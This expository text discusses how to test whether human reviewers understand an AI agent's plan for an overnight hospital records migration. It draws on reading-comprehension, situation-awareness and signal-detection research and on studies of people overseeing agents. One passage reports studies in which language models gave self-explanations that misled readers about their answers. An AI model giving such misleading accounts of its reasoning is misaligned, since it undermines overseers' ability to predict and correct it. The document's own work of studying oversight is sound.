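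Wolfe and Bowdle infer from this that a lecture that departs from the textbook's order can help students build lasting situation models, especially if they already know something about the subject. A hospital could try the same with its reviewers by giving them a short summary of the records plan arranged by location. The summary would list everything that happens to the old servers, then everything that happens to the new ones, and leave the timetable to the plan itself. The erasure and the backup would then appear together under "old servers". Later research on making texts less coherent has had mixed results, so the hospital should test the summary before relying on it.

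### Freezing a simulation

Researchers use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988, to test whether pilots and air traffic controllers can predict what comes next. While an operator works in a simulator, the experimenter freezes the simulation at an unexpected moment and blanks the displays. The operator then answers questions about the situation, and the experimenter compares the answers with the simulator's record.

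Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The questions cover all three. If a hospital simulated the records plan and froze it at 02:45, the questions might be:

- Perception: Which servers are the wards using? (The new ones.)
- Comprehension: What would the hospital lose if the new servers' disks failed now? (All the records, unless it has other backups, because the backup is incomplete.)
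- Projection: When will there next be two full copies? (At 03:30.)

The third question resembles a what-if question but leaves the conditions unchanged. It tests whether a reviewer can use their model of the plan to predict what happens, but not whether the model still works when something goes wrong. Adding "if the backup takes two hours" would make it a what-if question with the answer 04:30.

SAGAT scores predict performance only moderately well. *The validity of situation awareness for performance*, a 2022 paper by Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues, combined many studies that measured situation awareness with SAGAT and other methods. Correlations with performance varied a lot and averaged about 0.26, so differences in situation awareness accounted for about 7% (0.26 squared) of the differences in performance. Nobody should expect a perfect correlation, because an operator with good awareness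 can still make a bad decision, and one can sometimes perform well by following a routine. Still, a hospital could not rely on such a score alone to decide who may approve plans.

Critics also object that SAGAT depends on memory. An operator who knows where to look for an aircraft's altitude may not bother to remember it, and would do badly once the screen goes blank. Endsley replied with experiments in which pilots could still answer questions several minutes after a freeze. These results show that the pilots remembered a good deal, but they don't settle whether the job requires remembering.

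Others worry that the freezes interrupt the task and that the questions reveal what the experimenter considers important. Endsley found that freezes had no measurable effect on how well pilots performed. The second worry is harder to dismiss when the person tested is a reviewer, because someone who has just answered a question about full copies at 02:45 will probably count the copies in the next plan too.

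Francis Durso and colleagues developed an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method, which leaves the displays on and measures how quickly the operator answers. A quick answer suggests that the operator already knew the information or where to find it. In a 2021 review of 243 studies, Endsley found that the two methods predicted performance about equally well on average. Durso's method fits plan review better, because a reviewer normally has the plan on the screen. But the response times would need careful interpretation, because a reviewer who spends a minute tracing the disks may understand the plan better than one who answers at once.

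### Predicting what an AI model will do

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed similar tests for explanations of AI models in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In a forward simulation test, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In their counterfactual simulation test, the person sees an input and the model's output, then says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Later researchers mostly change the input themselves and ask the person to predict the new output.

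Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used both tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). They measured how well people predicted the outputs of models that classified text or rows of data, and whether any of five types of explanation improved the predictions. Very few did. One, which showed how much each feature of the input had contributed to the output, helped with rows of data. Another, which compared the input with typical examples, helped in the counterfactual test. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

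Comparing predictions made with and without an explanation is important because people can often predict a model's output from the input alone. If a model approves most loan applications, someone who always predicts "approved" will usually be right without understanding the model.

Those models were simple classifiers. In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the counterfactual test to language models that explain their own answers, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* In their example, a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would then expect the model to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader. Chen and colleagues found that this happened often with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that more convincing explanations didn't help readers predict the model's answers any better.

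*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues, 2025) extended the test from yes-or-no answers to longer pieces of writing. A model's explanations helped people predict how it would summarise news articles, but were less helpful for predicting its medical suggestions. The researchers suspect that the test is better suited to tasks that depend on skill than to tasks that depend on knowledge. Writing a plan depends on both, so it is hard to say which result better indicates how the test would work for plans.

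These tests measure whether a person can predict an AI model's behavior, which is different from understanding a plan it wrote. The question about late copying includes the condition that the agent does everything else at the planned times. A real agent might notice at 02:00 that the copying was still running and postpone the erasure. A reviewer who answers "the agent would wait" may understand the plan perfectly but be predicting what the agent would do.

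The tester should therefore ask two questions. "What would happen if the agent kept to these times?" tests the reviewer's understanding of the plan. "Would the agent keep to these times?" tests their understanding of the agent. The tester can mark the second answer only by running the agent in a simulation, preferably several times. A reviewer needs to answer both questions correctly. If they know that late copying would make the erasure disastrous but wrongly assume that the agent will wait, they may approve the plan without asking for a safeguard. A simple safeguard would be a condition in step 5 that the agent may erase the old copy only after checking that the new one is complete.

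### When a reader fails a transfer question

A reviewer who can't tell the airline how to move its bookings may still understand the records plan well. To answer the airline question, they also have to notice that the hospital's method is relevant and invent something to replace the read-only period, and they might be bad at either.

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak's experiments from the early 1980s show how often people fail to notice that something they already know is relevant to a new problem. They asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people find this without help. Some students first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. About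 30% of them then solved the tumour problem. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%.

Many of the students who failed without the hint had therefore understood the story well enough to use it. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have underestimated them.

The device experiments contain a similar failure. In one malfunction, the light for the main accumulator was on but the weapons didn't fire. The light meant that the main accumulator was working, so the fault had to be in the weapons, and there was no point in trying the secondary accumulator. The people who had learned the model had passed a quiz that covered this light, and everyone had practised the correct procedure. Yet after a week, only 11% of the people with the model and 21% of the rote group handled this malfunction correctly. Most of those who got it wrong tried the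 secondary accumulator. Kieras and Bovair think these people had merged the different procedures into one simple rule: always try the other accumulator before giving up. They might still have been able to explain the light if asked.

John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued more broadly in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999) that most transfer tests make people solve a problem alone and without resources, which is rarely how they use their knowledge. They suggest assessing how well people learn to deal with the new problem, for example by looking at the questions they ask. A reviewer who can't solve the airline's problem but asks "what happens to a booking that arrives during the replay?" has still identified the relevant difficulty.

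However, poor problem solving can't explain all the differences in these experiments. Kieras and Bovair assigned people to groups at random, so one group was unlikely to contain much better problem solvers than the other, at least in the experiment with 40 people. The group with the model took three times as many of the available shortcuts, and the model was the most likely reason. Random assignment makes transfer questions informative about groups, but it doesn't help a tester interpret one wrong answer from one reviewer.

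When testing one person, the tester can ask follow-up questions that need less invention. If the reviewer fails the airline question, the tester can point out that the hospital faced a similar problem and ask them to try again. If they still fail, the tester can return to the records plan and ask, "If a nurse could still change a dose on the old servers at 01:15, what might happen to that change?" The answer is that the replay might miss it, and the agent would then erase it at 02:00.

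| Airline question, first try | After the hint | Question about 01:15 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | – | – | Understands the method, from the plan or from earlier experience |
| Wrong | Right | – | Understands the method but didn't think of using it |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Understands the read-only period but can't invent a replacement |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Doesn't understand what the read-only period is for |

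These explanations are not certain, because a hint can teach the reviewer something, and a reviewer might get the last question wrong because they are tired or misread it. But the pattern is much more informative than a single failure.

The hospital should give more weight to what-if questions, because its reviewer has to judge whether this plan is safe and will never have to move an airline's bookings. A reviewer who understands what would happen to the 01:15 edit, and can answer the other what-if questions, has most of what the job requires even if they can't design a new system. The hospital should use transfer questions mainly when it expects the reviewer to repair or rewrite plans as well as approve them. Researchers who study people working with coding agents use both kinds of question because a developer may have to extend a program that an agent wrote.

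## Finding errors planted in a plan

With the questions so far, the reviewer knows where to look. At work, the reviewer gets a plan that looks finished and has to notice any errors without prompting. A tester can come closer to that situation by planting a flaw in the plan and seeing whether the reviewer finds it.

### Four kinds of flaw

Flaws differ in what a reader needs in order to find them. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* separates falsehoods, where a statement conflicts with a fact the reader may know, from factual contradictions, where two statements in the text conflict with each other. Because a plan is meant to be carried out, it can also go wrong in two other ways. A step may need something that isn't available at that point, or every step may work but the result may still defeat the plan's purpose.

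| Kind of flaw | Change to the records plan | What a reader needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A new opening line promises that the wards can edit records all night, but step 3 still makes them read-only | Both statements |
| Failed precondition | The agent starts the backup at 02:00 and erases the old copy at 03:00 | What is on the old servers' disks at 02:00, and how much room they have |
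| Clash with the facts | The plan omits the log and the replay, on the grounds that wards don't edit records at night | Some knowledge of hospitals |
| Defeated goal | The log starts at 22:30 instead of 22:00 | What happens to a single edit during the night |

A reader who knows nothing about servers can find the contradiction by comparing two sentences. Anyone who has worked in a hospital can easily spot and reject the false claim about wards without understanding the rest of the plan. Someone without that knowledge could read the plan ten times and not find it.

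The late log is probably the hardest of the four errors to find. No two sentences in the plan conflict, every step runs on time, and the agent would report that the move had succeeded. But if the agent copies a record at 22:05 and a nurse changes a dose in it at 22:20, the change is lost along with the old copy at 02:00.

Few edits would disappear this way. If the agent copies at a steady rate and edits fall evenly across the records, an edit made t minutes after 22:00 has a t/180 chance of landing on a record the agent has already copied. The average over the first half hour is 15/180, or one edit in twelve. Someone who checked a few records the next morning would probably find nothing wrong.

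### Contradictions that readers miss

Readers often miss even plain contradictions. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) told 94 students to search short texts for contradictions. Each student read three texts, on medieval plague, currency devaluation and media politics. Two of the texts ended with a sentence that contradicted the one before it, and the third had no contradiction. To get credit for finding a contradiction, students had to write down the numbers of the two sentences and explain the conflict. They kept the text in front of them, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

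Half the students read single paragraphs, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. The researchers also varied the grammar of the contradiction. In the politics text, one sentence reports frequent changes in voters' opinions. In one version, the next sentence gives a reason for "this stability", as if the reader already knew about it. In the other, it ends with "thus stabilizing political opinions", which presents the stability as new information.

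| Text | Contradiction worded as | Students who missed it | Missed it but rated their understanding 3 or 4 out of 4 | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Already known | 5 of 47 | 3 | 2.28 |
| One paragraph | New | 15 of 47 | 7 | 1.51 |
| Three paragraphs | Already known | 17 of 47 | 11 | 1.23 |
| Three paragraphs | New | 29 of 47 | 24 | 0.58 |

The d' values, which measure how well students told contradictory texts from sound ones, are rough calculations from the pooled rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of students who reported a contradiction in the last two sentences of a sound text, which was 15% for one paragraph and 19% for three. Students who read more text were therefore worse at telling whether there was a contradiction, not more cautious about reporting one.

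Glenberg and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "this stability" makes readers look back for what it refers to, and they find the opposite. Readers add new information to what they already have, and more paragraphs give them more places to attach it. The researchers think the ratings are high because readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, so a reader who misses the contradiction has no reason to lower the rating.

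In two earlier, unpublished studies, the same researchers used a 1,600-word text in which one passage contradicted something that readers could infer but the text never stated. This kind of error is closer to the late log. Nobody told the readers to look for contradictions. In the second study, 95% were confident they understood the passage, and none told the interviewers afterwards that they had noticed a problem. Some may not have understood the earlier part of the text, which would have left them with nothing to compare the passage with.

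Poor memory doesn't seem to be the main reason readers miss errors. In *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, a study of schoolchildren, even 12-year-olds accepted many essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies, although they could recall the information when asked and draw the necessary inferences. The children noticed explicit contradictions more often than implicit ones.

### How a reader can lose half of a contradiction

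In their 1992 article *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, José Otero and Walter Kintsch offered an explanation for why many of their readers missed contradictions in brief paragraphs. On a later recall test, these readers often remembered only one of the two conflicting statements, remembered neither, or explained the conflict away.

Otero and Kintsch used the construction-integration model to simulate how readers miss contradictions. Readers normally give important statements more weight, which helps them get the gist of a text. In the simulation, readers who miss a contradiction do this too much. They give so much weight to their overall interpretation, or to their prior beliefs, that a conflicting statement loses its activation.

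A small invented network shows how this could happen with the contradiction planted in the records plan. It has three propositions: the agent copies the records while the wards work, the wards can edit all night (the new opening line), and the wards are read-only from 01:00. The first proposition has a link of 1 to each of the others, and the other two, which conflict, have a link of −0.5 to each other. Each proposition also has a link of 1 to itself, except that the opening line's link to itself increases as the reader gives that line more weight. Activations can't fall below zero.

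| Opening line's self-link | Copying | Wards can edit all night | Wards are read-only from 01:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.271 | 0.271 |
| 1.5 | 0.427 | 0.407 | 0.166 |
| 3 | 0.293 | 0.707 | 0.000 |

With equal weights, both conflicting propositions stay active, so the reader can notice the conflict. At a weight of 3, the read-only period has disappeared from the reader's representation, so the opening line has nothing to conflict with. The reader would also recall only one of the two statements. The numbers are invented, so the network illustrates the explanation without testing it.

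A summary at the start of a plan may make errors harder for a reviewer to notice. If an agent opens its plan with "this procedure keeps two copies of the records at all times", the reviewer has a strong interpretation before they reach the steps that contradict it.

### Slowing down without noticing

Readers can also react to an inconsistency without being aware of it. In a 1993 experiment by Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien, people read about Mary, a strict vegetarian, who orders a cheeseburger several sentences later. They read the sentence about the order more slowly than people who had learned nothing about Mary's diet that conflicted with it. The delay is a sign of validation, the checking process described earlier. According to Richter and Rapp, readers routinely detect inconsistencies as long as memory brings back the relevant information.

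But "detect" here can mean only that people read more slowly. *Text validation*, a 2023 article by Murray Singer and colleagues, first confirmed that people slowed down at inconsistent sentences in a set of stories. When asked to judge whether the sentences were consistent with what came before, people overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. In a third experiment, the researchers turned the inconsistent sentences into direct questions. People answered these about as accurately as questions about consistent sentences, so they had the information but hadn't used it while reading.

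Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, repeated the judgment task with 180 people and 20 stories. In one story, two friends see men playing cards in a park, and much later one friend wants to go back to the chess game. Participants judged every sentence as they read, and rejected 56% of the inconsistent sentences but only 5% of the matching consistent ones. A picture of the card game made no reliable difference. In two further experiments, where only the picture showed which game it was, people missed even more of the inconsistencies. Readers may therefore be particularly likely to miss an inconsistency between a plan's diagram and its text.

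A tester can't use reading times to show that a reviewer has found a flaw, because a reviewer can pause over a flawed step and still approve the plan.

### Moses and the ark

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson published the first experiments on this effect, the Moses illusion, in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises them. Erickson and Mattson warned people that some questions might be unanswerable, but people still answered 52.3% of the distorted ones as if nothing were wrong. The rate fell to 26.5% when people instead judged statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" as true or false. The illusion disappeared when Nixon's name replaced Moses's.

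The usual explanation is partial matching, in which a reader accepts a word that is close enough to the right one. Moses is close enough to Noah because both are biblical figures, but Nixon isn't. A similar flaw in the records plan would be "02:00: erase the new copy". The wrong word belongs to the same subject as the right one, so a reviewer who expects the agent to clear out the old servers might miss it.

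Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people give Moses answers only out of politeness or laziness. Their multiple-choice version always included an option for questions that had no answer. In the second of their four experiments, people still gave the Moses answer to 52.6% of distorted questions, and the rate was nearly the same for facts they turned out to know. In the third experiment, some students won 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each incorrect one. They gave an average of 8.05 Moses answers to 20 distorted questions, compared with 9.58 for students who had no money at stake. So reviewers are probably somewhat more careful when the stakes are higher, but the hospital can't rely on that.

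Directing people's attention to the important word helps less than it seems to. In *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) had students study the correct facts beforehand, with either the key name ("NOAH") or the answer ("TWO") sometimes in capitals. Students caught 75% of the distorted questions after studying the name in capitals and 63% after studying the answer in capitals. But they also did slightly worse on sound questions, getting 90% right instead of 94%. On a measure that serves the same purpose as d', the researchers found no reliable difference in how well students told the two kinds of question apart. They concluded that the capitals had mostly made students readier to call any question distorted, though this shift was not statistically significant.

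The wording of a flaw seems to affect whether readers notice it. Kamas and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Baker and Wagner in which people overlooked a falsehood more often when the sentence presented it as already known. Glenberg and colleagues found that people overlooked contradictions less often when they were presented that way. One possible reason is that a phrase such as "this stability" sends readers back to a sentence they have just read, while they may accept a falsehood about the world as background. If so, readers would be most likely to miss a false claim that the backup has already replaced the old copy in a clause that takes it for granted, such as "now that the backup exists".

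### Counting false alarms

The capitals experiment shows why a tester can't just count the flaws a reviewer finds. Suppose two reviewers each read 20 plans, 10 flawed and 10 sound.

| | Flawed plans flagged | Sound plans flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 |
| Reviewer B | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 |

Reviewer A finds more flaws than reviewer B but is worse at telling flawed plans from sound ones. Under the usual assumptions behind d', if B became suspicious enough to flag half of the sound plans, as A does, B would find about 9 of the 10 flaws. If A became cautious enough to flag as few sound plans as B does, A would find only about 3.

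Which of them the hospital should put in charge tonight also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how common flaws are. A lets two flawed plans through and B lets five. If a flawed plan can destroy the archive and a false alarm takes ten minutes, A is the safer choice for now, and the hospital should try to make B more suspicious. But flaws may be rare in practice. If 10 in every 1,000 plans were flawed, A would flag 503 plans, 8 of them flawed, and B would flag 104, 5 of them flawed. Colleagues who saw A raise 495 false alarms would soon stop taking its warnings seriously.

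The tester also needs plans that contain no errors. The original records plan won't work, because a reviewer would be right to flag its ninety-minute gap. The tester could repair it by having the agent write the backup to separate disks and erase the old copy only when the backup is complete. A reviewer may still find a fault that the tester missed, so it is better to ask for the steps involved and the reason, as Glenberg and colleagues did, than to count every unexpected flag as the reviewer's mistake.

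Warning reviewers about errors can also distort the test. It prompts them to look for errors, which they may not do at work, and may make them flag more sound plans. Nor does a warning ensure that they find the errors. Glenberg's students and Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants all knew that errors might be present and still missed many. A tester who wants to know how someone normally reviews plans should give no special warning about a particular plan and should mix flawed plans with sound ones.

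### Does this rule guarantee success?

In the reading experiments, people had to notice that a statement conflicted with another statement or with something they knew. The task in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) was closer to approving a plan. Sixty-two people had to judge whether a set of rules would guarantee that a team of robots won a game.

The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. Engineers use such formal specifications to control what a robot may do, and often claim that people can easily interpret them. Siu and colleagues looked at 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on people.

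Each case showed a grid for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team. To win, blue had to reach the flag and bring it home without running into any of the stationary red robots. Participants chose one of three answers: the specification is valid because every plan that obeys it wins, invalid because no plan can obey it, or invalid because some plan that obeys it loses.

An invented example shows why this is hard. F[0,20] means "at some time between 0 and 20", and ∧ means "and":

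F[0,20](at the flag) ∧ F[0,20](at home)

A robot that fetches the flag and brings it home obeys this rule. But a robot that starts at home meets the second condition at time 0, so it can walk to the flag, stay there and lose without breaking the rule. A better version is F[0,10](at the flag ∧ F[0,10](at home)), which requires the robot to reach the flag and then get home within ten more units of time.

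Participants judged 30 cases each and got an average of 13.6 right, or 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. However, half the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time without reading anything would have scored about 50%.

The participants did lean towards "valid". By large margins, they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Such a plan shows that the rules allow a win, but participants had to decide whether the rules prevent a loss. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the records plan by approving it because it would succeed on a night when every disk works.

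Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format had no reliable effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the only cause of their mistakes. The 13 people who knew formal methods tended to score higher. They were also very confident, and equally so when they were wrong. Across all participants, confidence was negligibly higher for correct answers.

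The experiment was artificial, and all the participants were new to the task. Siu and colleagues caution against applying the numbers directly to people who validate real robots. But they reanalysed data from another group's study, in which people trained in a similar logic judged whether a particular sequence of events obeyed a rule. Those people did much better overall but still had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

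The follow-up experiment tested active learning, a teaching method in which people work with the material instead of only reading it. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports an average accuracy of 65%, higher than in the first experiment. Active learning can't explain the difference, because people did about equally well with active learning, with active learning plus feedback, and with neither.

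Siu and colleagues suggest training people in the skills of auditors and quality inspectors, who look for ways that rules can fail. They also suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid. For the records plan, a tester could show two versions, with the log starting at 22:00 in one and 22:30 in the other, and ask which is safer. The reviewer would no longer be tempted to say yes to everything, but the difference between the versions would show them where to look.

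### Errors that an agent made by itself

The flaws a tester plants may differ from the mistakes agents really make. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking an agent's own errors. The agent carried out tasks on the web and left a trace, a record of its steps and reasons. There were three studies with 12 people each, and the participants in the first two were employees of a large technology company.

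In the first study, people ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six people noticed the estimate, but none of the three reached the right answer. Only two people in the study realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State.

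In the second study, people used one of three kinds of summary to judge whether finished answers were correct. They could also see the full trace.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 0.93 |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 0.92 |
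| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 2.14 |

In the d' values, each misjudged right answer is a false alarm, and the earlier correction of half a yes and half a no applies. By these values, people with the linked text seem to have caught more errors than people with the flowchart only because they were generally more suspicious. The list of requirements and assumptions looks much better on both counts. But each summary came with different tasks, "insufficient information" counted as correct on some of them, and one changed answer would shift the scores considerably.

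People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process". These people had checked that the steps made sense, but not whether the agent had carried out each one properly. The researchers then designed a new interface based on the list and tested it in the third study. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

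These people were checking finished work, so some of the errors would not have been visible in a plan. For example, nobody could have predicted from a list of steps that the agent would fail to find the youth price. But a plan could have included the assumption about where the family lived. Testers may also forget to plant unstated assumptions, since planting one means leaving something out.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares planted and unplanted errors more directly, though the checkers were AI models, not people. The researchers planted changes in software that broke its documented behaviour but passed all the existing tests. They also collected real sessions in which a user later objected to a coding agent's decision. Kimi K3 was much better than GPT-5.6 Luna at identifying the planted changes, scoring 0.69 against 0.27 on one measure. On the real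 decisions the two were about level, with Luna slightly ahead on two of the three measures. The two tests used different material, so the difference in results may have several causes. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that whoever is best at finding planted flaws is also best at finding real ones.

Real flaws are also likely to be rarer than planted ones. In a 2005 study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images like those from a baggage scanner. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If plan reviewers behave similarly, a test in which half the plans are flawed will make them look better at finding flaws than they are in their ordinary work.

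### What a find or a miss proves

A reviewer who flags the late log and explains that a dose change made at 22:20 could be lost has almost certainly followed an edit through the plan. One who flags it because "logs should start first" may only know a rule, which is useful but won't help with flaws it doesn't cover. A reviewer who finds the contradiction about read-only wards has shown little more than careful reading. So a tester who plants only contradictions, which are the easiest flaws to write, will learn mostly about the reviewer's textbase.

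A missed error is harder to interpret. The reviewer may have skimmed the step, lacked a fact about hospitals, or noticed the problem and thought it too small to mention. They may also understand the plan well but never have asked themselves the right question. Readers in Singer and colleagues' experiment similarly overlooked inconsistencies that people could identify when asked directly.

The tester can tell some of these explanations apart by asking about the flaw afterwards. If a reviewer has approved the plan with the late log, the tester can ask, "The agent copies a record at 22:05 and a nurse changes it at 22:20. Where is that change at 03:00?" A reviewer who correctly replies that it is gone knew enough to find the flaw, and practice in tracing single edits might help them find the next one. A reviewer who replies that it is on the new servers needs to learn what the log is for.

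## Right answers that do not come from understanding the plan

A right answer can be as hard to interpret as a missed flaw. Suppose a reviewer correctly says that the hospital couldn't restore its records from the old servers at 03:00. They may have worked this out from the timetable, but they may also have guessed or picked the most likely option from a list. Some experienced engineers would say the same about any overnight move, because they distrust every backup until someone has tested it.

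### Answering without the text

Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, tested 197 college students on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Without the passages, students still scored well above chance. Those with high verbal SAT scores did better than the others, and the questions that were normally hard were still hard. The exam's owners later revised it, but *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* again found scores much better than chance and classed more than 60% of the questions as flawed.

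Other tests have the same weakness. In 2010 Chris Coleman and colleagues gave 253 college students the questions from the Nelson-Denny Reading Test without its passages. The students got between 44% and 47% right, although guessing among five options would give 20%. In 2006 Janice Keenan and Rebecca Betjemann did the same with the Gray Oral Reading Test, which psychologists use to diagnose reading disorders in children. Without the passages, people answered 56 of its 65 questions correctly more often than they would by guessing. Children with a reading disorder did as well as other children on the questions that didn't need the passage, but worse on the questions that did. A test with too many questions that don't need the passage could therefore miss the reading difficulty it was meant to find.

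Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked students how they answered the questions without the passages. Students most often said they had chosen answers that were consistent with the other questions, or had used all the questions and options together to reconstruct the passage's main theme. These methods also worked best.

The same could happen with the records plan. The question "Could the erasure come after the backup?" shows that the plan contains both steps and suggests that the erasure comes first. A reader who has seen it already has part of the answer to the next question, about how many copies exist. A tester can reduce the problem by showing one question at a time, not letting people go back, and leaving the questions that reveal most until the end.

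Researchers disagree about what the SAT results mean. Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin disputed the conclusion that the scores depended heavily on things other than understanding the passages. In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996), they examined how questions in a set help people guess the answers to the others. In *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, Katz's group pointed to the high correlation between scores with and without the passages. That correlation doesn't settle the matter, because people who are good at understanding a passage may also be good at reconstructing a missing one. Either way, a tester who wants to know whether someone understands a particular plan can't give credit for answers that people could reach without the plan.

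### The no-plan baseline

The remedy is to measure how well people do without the plan. The no-plan baseline is the share of questions that comparable people answer correctly when they haven't read it. Suppose reviewers get 75% right after reading the records plan, and similar people who haven't read it get 55%. The plan has added 20 percentage points out of a possible 45:

share of possible gain = (score with plan − baseline) / (1 − baseline) = (0.75 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.44

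In other words, people could answer 55 of 100 questions before reading the plan, and reading it let them answer 20 of the other 45. The formula assumes that reading the plan never turns a right answer into a wrong one, which isn't always true. An engineer might know that the agent should make the backup first, then read a confident opening summary and wrongly conclude that the order doesn't matter.

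If the tester used chance instead of a measured baseline, the result would look better. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, and the same formula gives (0.75 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.67. But people without the plan scored 55%, so a large part of that apparent gain did not come from reading it.

The people who provide the baseline have to resemble the reviewers. Education Week (1994) reports that Powers and Wilson compared 350 high school juniors who answered questions without the passages with 10,000 students who had the passages when they took the revised SAT in a trial. The juniors did better than chance but worse than the other students, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions. But Powers and Wilson describe the juniors as verbally able. If they were better readers than the average student in the trial, the comparison understates how much the passages helped.

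In *PoTeC*, Jakobi, Kern and colleagues (2025) measured separately how well experts and non-experts could answer questions about passages they hadn't seen. They had written the questions for a study of eye movements during reading, which used 12 passages from German university textbooks, six on biology and six on physics. To check the questions, they gave them to 35 people who weren't in that study. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25% correct.

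| People who had not read the passages | Biology questions right | Physics questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Biology graduates (9 people) | 35% | 21% |
| Physics graduates (13 people) | 32% | 19% |
| People with neither degree (13 people) | 30% | 21% |

Every group did significantly worse than similar people who had read the passages. Even the physics graduates couldn't answer the physics questions from what they already knew, so a tester can write questions that require more than knowledge of the subject. Among the people who read the passages, graduates in the subject did better than most of the other groups, probably because they used their knowledge to understand the text. A situation model requires this use of knowledge, so a tester shouldn't try to remove the advantage.

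### Why experts are the hardest to score

Many obvious questions about a server move have answers that an engineer already knows, unlike Jakobi and colleagues' questions. Suppose that on a 20-question test, beginners typically get 6 right without the plan and experts get 17. After reading the plan, one beginner gets 15 and one expert gets 19.

| | Baseline | With the plan | Share of possible gain | Share with one more wrong answer |
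|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 9/14 = 0.64 | 8/14 = 0.57 |
| Expert | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/3 = 0.33 |

The beginner gained nine answers and the expert gained two, but their shares of the possible gain are almost the same. The expert's share depends on only three questions, so one more wrong answer would halve it. It is also uncertain because the baseline comes from other experts. If this expert could have answered 18 questions without the plan, the share would be 1/2. The tester could instead set the baseline by questioning the same person before they read the plan, but those questions would show them what to look for.

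Using the beginners' score of 6 out of 20 as the baseline would be wrong and would hide the problem. The expert would have made 13/14 of the possible gain, or 0.93, and would seem to have understood the plan very well.

It is better to choose questions where the plan departs from normal practice. One example is "At 02:15, how many full copies of the records exist?" An engineer who hasn't read the plan, or who skims it and answers from experience, would probably say at least two, which is wrong.

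Better still, the tester can write two versions of the plan that need different answers. The original has a period after the wards move when only one full copy exists, but the repaired version described earlier, with the backup on separate disks, does not. If half the reviewers read each version, answering "yes, there is" without using the plan will be right for one group and wrong for the other. Across both groups, answers based only on general knowledge can't do better than 50%.

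### When the reviewer can look at the plan

A test is closer to the reviewer's actual job if they can look at the plan while answering, but recall questions then show only whether they can find the right step.

In *Comprehension and Question Answering*, Pourafzal (1984) had sixth-graders read a story and a passage about the discovery of penicillin. The pupils recalled the texts, then answered questions with and without the texts in view. When they could look back, their answers were highly literal and depended on question-answering skills as well as comprehension. Pourafzal concluded that questions answered without the text were a better measure of comprehension.

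That conclusion makes less sense for reviewers, who don't need to remember the times. A simpler solution to the problem of literal answers is to give them no credit. If a reviewer answers the question about restoring the records by quoting "write a backup of the new servers", the tester should ask whether that backup would be usable at 03:00.

Having the text in view doesn't make inference questions easy. In one experiment in *Supporting comprehension* (Hildenbrand and Wiley, 2025), undergraduates took practice tests of inference questions, some with the text and others without it. Having the text raised scores on the multiple-choice version from 46% to 57%.

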